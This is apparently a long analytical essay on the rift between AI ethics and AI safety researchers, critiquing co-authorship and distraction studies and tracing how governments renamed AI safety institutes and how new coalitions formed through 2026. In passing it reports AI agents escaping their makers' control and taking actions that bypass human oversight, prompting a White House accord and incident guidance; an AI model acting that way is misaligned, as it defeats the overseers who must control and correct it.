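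Ethics researchers can reply that some present harms are irreversible too, such as years lost to wrongful imprisonment. They can also question whether a catastrophe has to be a single sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh has argued separately that an existential catastrophe could be accumulative, with many smaller harms weakening institutions until they can no longer withstand a shock. On that view, the present harms on the list could together bring about the catastrophe. The AI Now Institute, a research group on the ethics side, instead connects its concerns through the power of a few large technology companies, which its 2025 report on AI treats as the main problem. This makes its remit look less like a list of separate issues.

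Ethics researchers' habit of dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect" has become harder to defend as the models have improved. It was always a risky basis for setting priorities, because it depended on the models not becoming much more capable.

### The case for working together

The two communities want many of the same laws. Both think technology companies rarely take responsibility for the harm they cause, and both support stronger regulation and independent scrutiny. An auditor with access to a company's model could check in one visit whether it shows racial bias and whether it gives help with biological weapons. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, together proposed three American policies meant to address both present and future harms. More joint campaigns followed in 2025 and 2026.

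A better reason to cooperate is that a safeguard against one harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language in models had also biased the models against marginalized groups. Researchers who knew only about toxicity could easily have missed this. Researchers in both fields also doubt the tests that companies use to evaluate AI, for much the same reason: the tests often do not measure what their names suggest.

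AI ethics and AI safety researchers want opposite things on some questions. Many ethics researchers would like companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anybody run and modify a model, because this limits the companies' power. Many safety researchers fear that published weights would help terrorists or criminals. A joint organization would have to choose a side or keep quiet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems but leave open whether the two communities should merge, since forcing them together could dilute independent lines of research. The gay rights groups that Levitsky studied in Chicago worked in roughly this way, each keeping to its own speciality.

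### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers that were not about either subject, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. Papers with keywords from just one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and only 609 papers, or 9.5%, had keywords from both.

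They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The paper gives two further figures, which make it possible to check what this means. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. For every collaboration across the divide, there were therefore about 2.77 within safety (0.735 / 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 / 0.318). The share within a camp is then:

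(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

If people had chosen partners without regard to camp, the same numbers would give about 51%, so the separation looks large. But the calculation only works if everybody belongs to one camp or the other, and 51% of the 4,564 authors in the analysis, all of whom had at least two papers, had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out or assigned them to the nearer camp. Either choice makes the divide look cleaner than it is, because it hides the people most likely to bridge it.

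Part of the result also comes from the method itself. Two people count as collaborators if they wrote a paper together, and the keywords in that paper help determine which camp each belongs to, so co-authors will tend to get the same label even if neither cares which camp the other is in. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but this comparison cannot correct for the problem because shuffling removes the similarity that the method creates.

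The keywords are also a rough guide. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keyword search wrongly picked out 41% of the papers that weren't about safety and 56% of those that weren't about ethics. The language model was much better at removing irrelevant papers, and its results matched those of two human judges more than 90% of the time, but the keywords still determined which camp a paper belonged to. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to customers could count partly as safety research.

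Roytburg and Miller claim in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but their results table measures authors. In the table, 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the ethics and safety labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore arises because a few people write a great many papers, and it has little to do with ethics and safety.

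The evidence of a split from co-authorship distance is also modest. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But pairs of ethics researchers were connected this closely slightly less often than pairs from opposite camps, at 15.0%, presumably because safety researchers collaborate more widely.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers write about the other camp. They collected 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper, except 19 with no full text available, from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field's positions and on how far it combined the concerns of both fields. They counted scores of 3 or 4 as high and lower scores as low, which gave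 four possible modes.

| Mode | Discusses the other field's positions | Combines both fields' concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 1,691 | 1,682 | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. The scores don't separate papers that deliberately refuse to engage with the other field, as the name suggests, from papers that are about something else. For example, a researcher who makes image software more reliable in fog has no particular reason to discuss ethics conferences. The category also includes papers that mention the other field in passing, which make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers. It is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual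 without a comparison pair, such as two neighbouring branches of medicine.

The language model's judgements were also less reliable than the precise totals make them appear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was initially 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination. They then read the model's explanations where they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores when they found the explanations convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, though some of the increase may have come from persuasive explanations rather than more accurate scoring.

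They checked every paper that the model first placed in a rare mode, but only 100 of those it labeled disengaged. Even if all 100 labels were correct, up to about 3% of the rest, or around 100 papers, could be wrong. That is a large number compared with the total of 163 papers in the rare modes.

But open hostility is rare in the research literature. Of the 91 papers that seriously discuss the other side's positions, 59 try to combine the two fields' concerns and 32 attack the other side. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. The public quarrel took place mostly in letters, magazine articles and social media posts, which neither study covers.

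An AI safety group that wants to take up present harms needs expertise that few of its researchers are likely to have. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Few people have published serious work in both AI safety and AI ethics, so a group that widens its mission will probably have to recruit from a community that includes its critics, or risk the trespassing Ballantyne describes.

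### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

According to the distraction argument, warnings of AI catastrophe take attention and money away from harms that are already happening. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The warnings are supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to aim laws at future systems. Each of these effects is then supposed to draw effort away from present harms.

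Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the first step. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, though readers can check the reasoning.

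Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument that warnings of existential risk from AI distract the public from its immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, conducted between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

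The table shows how people who read about threats to humanity differed from the control group. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be chance after the researchers adjusted for the many tests they ran.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, unclear |
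| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, on most measures, no less worried about present harms. The exception was in the second experiment, where ratings of how serious an immediate harm would be fell by 0.42 points. Reading about extinction may well make biased hiring seem less serious, but the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose result is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

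The LessWrong post called these findings "rather definitive", which is too strong for a single reading of five headlines. Hoes said more carefully, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones. The hypothesis also covers only whether talk of long-term risks distracts from present ones. Safety researchers complain of the reverse, that talk of present harms crowds out discussion of extinction, and a commenter on the post rightly pointed out that the findings are not evidence against that complaint.

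Psychologists had already studied the general idea as the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* by surveying the same British residents before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents took climate change no less seriously during the pandemic. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

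People can evidently worry about several things while talking about only one. The distraction argument is therefore stronger when it is about what gets discussed rather than what people fear. A minister with an hour for AI, or an editor with one space on the front page, has to choose a subject, however many dangers they fear. An experiment that asks members of the public to rate their concern can't detect that choice.

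### Money, laws and news coverage

Ethics groups did not find it harder to raise money, at least at first, contrary to the prediction that is easiest to check. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $1 million over three years to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. In August 2023, after both letters, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. Ford's support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

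Foundations plan grants months ahead, so they may have committed some of this money before the letters appeared. Funding for AI ethics might also have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Or the safety community's letters might have helped its critics get funding by making AI a subject that foundations wanted to address.

Legislators and officials also paid attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic misuse. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords adopted the distraction argument. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, though it would not rule out catastrophe. The best evidence that catastrophic risks do crowd out present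 harms is the agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four sessions on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers. One subject can displace another at a two-day meeting because the number of sessions is fixed, whereas an executive order can be lengthened to cover both.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, said in a comment quoted on LessWrong that he had been wrong to think warnings of catastrophe would distract from AI's present harms. He said he had been wrong about both individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he was giving up an argument that had favoured his own side,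 but he did not measure the effect.

There is less evidence about journalists. Reuters, Fox Business and PC Gamer all covered critics' objections to the pause letter, but their stories were mostly about the quarrel, and a reader would have learned more about Musk than about the workers who label data for AI companies. A count of stories about wrongful arrests or biased lending before and after March 2023 would be a better test. Even that count would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had appeared only four months earlier and changed how much newspapers wrote about every aspect of AI.

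## How governments widened and narrowed "AI safety"

While researchers argued about which harms belonged to AI safety, governments used the phrase in the names of summits and public institutes, then began dropping it within two years. The institutes are only comparison cases, because they test AI systems for ministers and can't refuse a new name. But their founding papers and renamings are dated, so anyone can check what they covered before and after politicians attacked the word "safety", which is rarely possible for private organizations that warn of catastrophe.

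### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). One paragraph called fairness, privacy, bias, deceptive content and many other issues "critically important". The next covered the "serious, even catastrophic, harm" that could come from misuse or loss of control of the most capable models. The work programme at the end included only the risks from these models.

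Fewer governments took part in the practical work. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with ten companies, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), and China was not one of the ten countries.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, made innovation and inclusion goals equal to safety. The wider agenda had not yet displaced the original subject of catastrophic risk. At Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, which was the most specific promise on the subject from any of the summits.

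France dropped "safety" from the summit's title when it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, covered unequal access, the market power of large companies, jobs and energy use. About 60 countries and organizations signed, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. He attacked heavy regulation and promised that American AI would never become a tool of "authoritarian censorship".

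The broader agenda may not explain why Britain and the United States didn't sign the summit's declaration. Both had signed at Bletchley, where the text also mentioned bias and deception, and the American government had changed since then. The agenda may have been a reason for Britain, whose government wanted more about security.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. The American delegation promoted AI exports and adoption and called for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States still endorsed the closing declaration, as did China. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but was not binding, which probably made it easy to endorse.

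### New names for the institutes

| Body | First name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by October 2026) |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

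The British institute had a broad remit at first. Testing advanced AI was the first of its three core functions, and the government's example of this work was a way to analyse training data for bias, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. The institute's founding paper also listed effects on society alongside weapons, weak safeguards and loss of control.

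Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit. The UK government's release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on national security and crime and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the name reflected serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

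The institute stopped working on one present harm, bias, and took on two others, fraud and child abuse, though ministers called this a sharper focus. A new criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, would work on these crimes. The new remit was not much narrower, but it was easier to defend, because voters disagree about how much the state should do about bias, while no party defends fraud or child abuse.

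It is also unclear how much the work changed. Kyle said the work "won't change", Computer Weekly reported. Loss of control fits awkwardly under "security", because it can happen without an attack, yet in July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. In late 2026 the institute still described its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and its home page featured a study of how chatbots persuade people.

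The American institute changed more. The Biden administration had placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the tasks it set for the institute's outside partners, and had told them to reduce "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute. He told it to test for dangers involving cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden flaws in foreign AI, and to oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

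### Staff, money and access to models

In October 2026, after the British institute had dropped "safety" from its name, the government promised it another £120 million (about $161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also promised £100 million for a laboratory to guard against biological threats. The new name probably wasn't the main reason for the institute's funding. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been involved in security incidents during testing, which would have made almost any government more willing to pay.

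Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain's extra money would fund the American centre for 16 years. The US government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has been filling in.

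In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring more money.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. It does still publish guidance. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how far AI helps people do dangerous things, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Outsiders can therefore read how the centre thinks companies should test models, but not the results of its own tests. This puts the centre in a poor position, because its value depends on other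 people believing those results.

Even so, the government's access to models has improved. The first institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which its successor renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions, ExecutiveGov reported. In May 2026 the successor added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before its release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary. Its rules were confidential, so a coalition of advocacy groups sent Trump a letter in September, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking him to publish them.

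The administration disliked the word "safety," but more companies promised it early access than had promised it to the institute with "safety" in its name.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a safety pact, after months of reports that AI agents had escaped their makers' control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

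Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies complied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". A reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for stricter rules.

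In 2026, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." The order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals people have set, so it includes spam filters.

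Outside government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical mind that surpasses people at nearly everything. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban it. Under the White House's broader definition, his ban would also cover spam filters.

### How "safety" became a partisan word

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think governments brought the backlash on themselves by joining it to bias, misinformation and content moderation, the policing of what people post online. Their argument has five steps:

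1. Officials put very different harms under one heading. Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), named bias and disinformation in the same sentence as threats to national security.
2. Many Republicans already saw official work against disinformation as censorship. About a month after the order, Trump promised to cancel it and, in the same sentence, to ban the use of AI to censor Americans.
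3. A product failure gave them a memorable example. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms, because its developers had tried to make pictures of people more diverse.
4. Politicians applied the complaint to the whole subject. The Republican platform of 2024 accused Biden's order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Vance brought up Gemini's pictures in the Paris speech in which he dismissed AI safety, and Lutnick complained of censorship "under the guise of national security" when he renamed the institute.
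5. Officials then removed the word from the institute and from its partners' work.

Each step happened, and the politicians themselves linked most of them. Trump made his promise before the Gemini affair, so the pictures could at most have strengthened a complaint he was already making.

The administration kept the work on catastrophic risk, which is harder to explain if the topic of bias had discredited everything grouped with it. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to take misinformation, diversity and climate change out of its guidance on AI risk, but gave the renamed centre more work on weapons and cyber-attacks. Republicans in Congress also continued to support testing. In June 2026, a House committee passed Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law and authorize its funding, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by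 House Science* (2026).

The administration went further in October 2026, when NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance advises companies on what to do when AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that bypass human oversight, which amounts to loss of control. The backlash evidently damaged the phrase "AI safety" more than the idea.

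Some people also opposed warnings of catastrophe for reasons unrelated to bias. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In Munich, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", according to the government's text of *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Amodei became what Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman" while he was the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down. An institute that had never mentioned bias would still have faced opposition from people who thought its warnings were wrong or bad for business.

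Japan's AI Safety Institute published a testing guide in 2024 that covered fairness and misinformation as well as security, but it kept its name when the United States and Britain renamed theirs. A broad remit seems to have endangered such institutes mainly where political parties were already fighting about censorship.

The new official term has since divided politicians, though it covers no additional harms. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, ordered state agencies to keep using the old term, and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too. A president's endorsement alone can apparently make a word partisan in a country this polarized.

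### Lobbying, China and the change of government

Industry lobbying explains part of what happened. Developers wanted fewer rules, and both governments began to talk about growth. Kyle's announcement came with an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to find economic uses for the company's AI. But companies gained little when NIST deleted "fairness" from a research plan. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and "ideological neutrality" first, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains. Developers are unlikely to have lobbied for this new requirement. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support.

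Competition with China explains the new tasks better. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the Action Plan described America as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A country in such a race has good reason to look for flaws in its rival's models and to refuse international rules. In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even after progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But Biden also competed with China, restricting its supply of advanced chips, and his officials still used the word "safety", so rivalry doesn't explain why Trump's officials took such trouble to delete it.

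The simplest explanation is the change of government in Washington. New presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders, and Trump would probably have cancelled Biden's even if it had covered only biological weapons. He might also have renamed the institute. If so, his officials' complaints about censorship were partly a justification for something they already meant to do.

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 but kept the institute's name for seven months, so its election victory was not the immediate cause of the change. British politics also had no comparable fight over "woke AI". The government renamed the institute days after Vance's speech in Paris and promised to stay away from "freedom of speech", although the institute had never had any power over what people said. The promise makes most sense as reassurance for Americans. Kyle announced the change at a conference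 in Munich, where Vance said the same day that European governments, including Britain's, were suppressing speech. No published document shows that Washington asked for the new name, and ministers may have chosen it without being asked because they wanted growth and better relations with Trump.

Grouping the harms together therefore probably made "AI safety" easier to attack in the United States, and it determined which parts of the work officials cut first. But it does not seem to have been necessary for the attack. The case only partly fits the definition of backlash used for warning organizations, because Trump and his advisers were never friendly to Biden's policy.

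### The harms that lost their place

Ethics researchers saw the same events as governments abandoning people whom AI was already hurting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the UK AI Safety Institute's work. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focused on the safety institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, and warned that the most advanced models had security weaknesses that made them risky to use in defence. On this view, the safety institute had given up work on bias for work that might help put unreliable systems into military use.

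The practical loss in Britain was probably modest. Harm from bias often comes from fairly simple software that welfare offices and employers use, and the institute mostly tested the newest general-purpose models. Other public bodies enforce the laws on discrimination and data protection. But those bodies have fewer people who understand advanced AI than the institute does, and this shortage matters more as employers and officials come to rely on general-purpose models.

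The loss is greater in the United States, where companies as well as NIST's own testers use its guidance to decide which risks to look for. A deletion from that guidance can change what a bank or a hospital checks before it installs a system. The government still cares about political bias, and its purchasing rules require models to be politically neutral. Those rules may satisfy conservatives who feel lectured by chatbots, but they don't help an applicant whom hiring software rejects because of her age.

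## AI safety groups and their new allies

While governments were dropping the word "safety", AI safety groups were finding supporters in both American parties. By March 2026, unions, church leaders, parents' groups and conservative broadcasters had signed the same text as AI researchers. Some joined after an AI safety group had taken up their concerns. That autumn, other groups took up superintelligence without a safety group doing this for them, so it is hard to tell how much the safety groups gained by widening their missions.

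### Bridging and extension

Sociologists use the word "frame" for a movement's account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what to do about it. In 1986 David Snow and three colleagues described how movements adjust their frames to recruit people. In frame bridging, a group reaches people who already hold compatible views but have no connection with it. In frame extension, a group expands its frame to include concerns that are incidental to its aims but important to the people it wants to recruit.

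If a town opposes a data centre because the company won't say how much water it will use, an AI safety group might tell residents that the same company keeps its safety tests secret. This is bridging, because both complaints are about a company withholding information. If the group then campaigns about the town's water supply, it is extending its frame. Extension widens the group's mission, and people may fairly question what AI researchers know about water supplies. It can also divide a movement. Robert Benford, one of Snow's co-authors, later found that extension led to disputes over purity and turf in the American nuclear disarmament movement.

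How much a group gains by widening its mission depends on how many of its new supporters will do anything for the original cause. Suppose a narrow campaign recruits 10,000 people and 60% of them write to Congress about superintelligence, producing 6,000 letters. A broad campaign that recruits 50,000 people needs 12% of them to write in order to match that. Below 12%, the broad campaign produces less support for the original cause despite its larger membership. Heaney and Rojas found that hybrid antiwar groups brought larger crowds to demonstrations, but crowd size doesn't show what share of new supporters will act on the original cause. Any AI safety group with an email list could calculate that share, though none seems to have published it.

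### One demand, then thirty-three

Since 2014, the Future of Life Institute has worked on what it calls extreme large-scale risks, and its focus areas are AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. All three could kill enormous numbers of people. A chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager can do serious harm, but it isn't obviously an extreme large-scale risk.

In October 2025 the institute published a statement whose only demand was a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A brief preamble listed several concerns, from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction, and anyone could sign even if they shared only one of them.

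The next text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, was much longer. A coalition drafted it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, as Hardin (2026) announced for the institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The declaration's five themes are human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies.

| | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
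|---|---|---|
| Demands | One | 33 principles |
| Examples | No superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support | Labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, criminal liability for executives over some egregious harms |
| Prominent supporters | AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice | Bengio, Bannon, Rice, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies |
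| What supporters have to accept | One ban, for any reason | A long list, including points outside their own field |
| How to tell whether a government has complied | Check whether it has banned superintelligence | Check each principle separately |

Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, had already signed the one-demand statement. So had the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People who agree on little else could accept one demand more easily than thirty-three, so the declaration's breadth doesn't explain its most surprising signatories.

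The longer text did bring in organizations. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Common Cause and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A union can more easily justify signing a text to its members if it also protects their interests. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, supported the declaration too. The 2023 pause letter had mostly angered AI ethics researchers, so her support suggests that a broad text can appeal to some of them, although she is only one person.

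Long lists are hard to agree on. If an organization had a 98% chance of accepting each of the 33 principles, and its views on each were independent, it would have only a 51% chance of accepting all of them (0.98 to the power of 33). In practice, the chance is higher, because an organization that accepts one principle will probably accept the next. But drafters still have an incentive to keep each principle mild enough that no organization leaves because of it.

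In the poll that accompanied the declaration, the most popular principle was "Humanity must remain in control of AI", which 83% of respondents accepted. The second most popular, at 77%, was that companies must not exploit children or undermine their wellbeing through AI that creates emotional attachment. The institute's original concern was therefore slightly more popular than the newer one. But few people would say that humanity should lose control, and respondents could accept the principle without supporting any particular law.

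The institute also launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which all had Senate elections in 2026. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said in the announcement of the declaration that AI companies had harmed children and were about to destroy jobs and concentrate power. He spoke of a "race-to-replace humans" but didn't mention extinction. Someone who first heard of the institute that month could easily have mistaken it for a consumer or labour group.

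Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 members, including the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It works on policy, markets and designs for AI systems, so the institute now belongs to a project even broader in scope than the declaration.

### Groups that came from the other direction

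In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He had spent his career on economic inequality, but that February he visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley to meet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would kill everyone, and in April he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss uncontrolled AI. An essay in Common Dreams credited him with moving the issue "inside progressive politics".

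Several advocacy groups made a similar move that autumn. They are comparison cases because none of them was founded to warn of AI catastrophe.

Fight for the Future had campaigned against the use of AI for surveillance and war. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". She warned that swarms of AI agents could cause immense harm. But she distanced herself from the company leaders who were asking for a pause that week, and opposed any rules that would weaken open source models or protect the largest firms. She also wanted companies to answer for the harm they had already done. Greer took up the warning of AI safety researchers, but many of them would disagree with her about rules for open models.

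Food & Water Watch, a membership group that campaigns on farming, water and fossil fuels, asked its members to write to Congress in support of the Sanders–Casar bill. Its appeal, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said that "top AI scientists" put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity above 10%. The letter the group drafted for members attributes that figure to only one scientist, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, and misspells the company's name twice. It also accuses the same people of ruining communities with "dirty AI data centers", which links the new warning to the group's existing campaign.

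The group's main work on AI didn't change. In November it publicized a letter in which more than 160 organizations opposed AI data centres on public land (Gladstone, 2026, *160+ Groups to Congress*). A week later it published *It’s Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) under the heading of data centres. At the end of the month it promised never to use generative AI in its own content. *Food & Water Watch’s Promise to You* (DiFelice, 2026) presented that pledge alongside the group's demand for a data centre moratorium. Most AI safety researchers would find the pledge odd, since many of them study AI models by using them every day.

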